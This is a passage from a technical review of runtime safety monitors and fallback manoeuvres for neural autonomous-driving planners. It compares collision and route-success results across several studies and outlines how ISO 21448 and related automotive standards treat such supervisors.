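Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran the same scenarios with and without a monitor. They used UniAD, a neural network that plans a car's path from camera images, in a simulator that recreates real streets. Their monitor, RiskMonitor, was trained on labelled examples to predict whether a planned path would lead to a collision. After the monitor's first alarm, the car braked to a standstill. For comparison, they also triggered the brakes with a simple rule that checks whether the planned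 path overlaps the predicted position of another road user.

The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, out of 1,000 runs for each setup.

| Other road user | No monitor | Simple rule | RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Approaching from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| Average of the three | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

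Braking prevented nearly all collisions with stationary objects but far fewer head-on collisions, probably because stopping doesn't take the car out of the other vehicle's path. RiskMonitor's advantage over the simple rule was also largest there.

This is much stronger evidence than a count of alarms before recorded crashes, but it doesn't support uncertainty scores in particular. Monte Carlo dropout identified the dangerous plans in these scenarios no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), and the team didn't connect it to the brakes. Every scenario was dangerous, so needless stops carried no penalty.

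On ordinary recorded drives, needless stops would have been frequent. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor detected only 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a plan led to a collision, depending on the planner. It detected 71% to 84% of them with a false alarm every 30 seconds. Xiong's team had only 50 minutes of test driving, too little to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

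*AutoAgent0* (2026) includes a direct test of an uncertainty monitor. The planner, SparseDriveV2, scores several candidate paths. The monitor computed the entropy and margin of those scores, much as a supervisor does with softmax outputs, and signaled the car to slow down when the planner was uncertain. The car followed the slower plan only if a rule-based check rated it higher than the original. The test ran once on each of 160 simulated routes, half of them ordinary and half with unusual events.

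| Added to the planner | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| RSS safe-distance rule | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

The uncertainty monitor barely changed the driving score, but the number of successful routes fell by more than a quarter. The comparison does not include collision counts for the monitor, so the car may have become safer while getting stuck more often. In an example with another braking method, the car braked, stalled and ran out of time. In some runs, however, the warning was too brief to trigger any action.

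### Recovering after the car has slowed

AutoAgent0 did better because it also looks for a way to continue. When its rules reject every path the planner offers, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle. The rules check the resulting path, and if they reject it, the model tries again. A separate experiment added the parts one at a time:

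| Setup | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rules that reject unsafe paths | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Rejecting unsafe paths prevented most collisions, but the car then had only a cautious fallback and completed slightly fewer routes. With recovery manoeuvres, it completed more routes but had almost three times as many collisions, because a car that drives around an obstacle can hit something that a stopped car would not. The model also takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, which is too long in an emergency where the car must brake within three seconds.

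*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) separated failures of detection from failures of recovery. Its monitor checked driving commands, not a classifier's uncertainty. In a simple motorway simulator, Tsai and Hariri injected faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up its travel budget. The monitor predicted where each command would lead over the next few steps. If the predicted result was unsafe or made the trip impossible to complete, the car slowed down and kept to its lane instead.

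The monitor raised the share of successful trips from 0.44 to 0.73, with 108 runs per method. A simpler monitor that checked only the current situation detected faults in 41% of runs but left the success rate at 0.44, because it often reacted too late to prevent failure. The success rate was 0.52 with one step of prediction and 0.72 with four, and more steps added almost nothing.

The fallback had activated in all 30 of the remaining failures. The monitor detected the fault late or not at all in nine of them, so a better detector alone would have prevented at most nine of these failures. In the other 21, the monitor detected the fault in time but the fallback still failed. Dense traffic was a factor in 21 of the 30 failures.

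A fallback can fail because the software chooses it without checking whether it is safe. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) criticises an earlier system, AESOP, for steering towards a preset place without considering the safety of the path. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a planner that prepares for an alarm by choosing only actions from which the vehicle can still reach a safe state within a fixed number of steps. The designer must decide how large a perception error the planner should tolerate before triggering the fallback. A larger tolerance means fewer interruptions but more cautious driving the rest of the time.

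### What the safety standards cover

ISO 26262, the established automotive standard, covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when a classifier misreads a sign. Borg and colleagues outline the ISO 21448 process as of 2022. The manufacturer identifies hazardous situations, changes the system where the risk is unreasonable, tests it in the known situations, and then searches for unknown ones. ISO 21448 doesn't cover deliberate attacks, including adversarial images.

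*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* argues that this process should lead to a requirement for a supervisor, because driving in conditions too different from the training data is a major hazard. The researchers infer this from the 2019 version rather than quoting a rule from it. SMIRK's developers derived such a requirement from their own hazard analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 specifically addresses artificial intelligence in road vehicles, but Borg's team still listed it as a future standard in 2022.

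Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer has to repeat the risk analysis after adding a supervisor, because this changes the system. For SMIRK, that analysis would have to include the road worker whom the pedestrian detector recognised but the autoencoder rejected.
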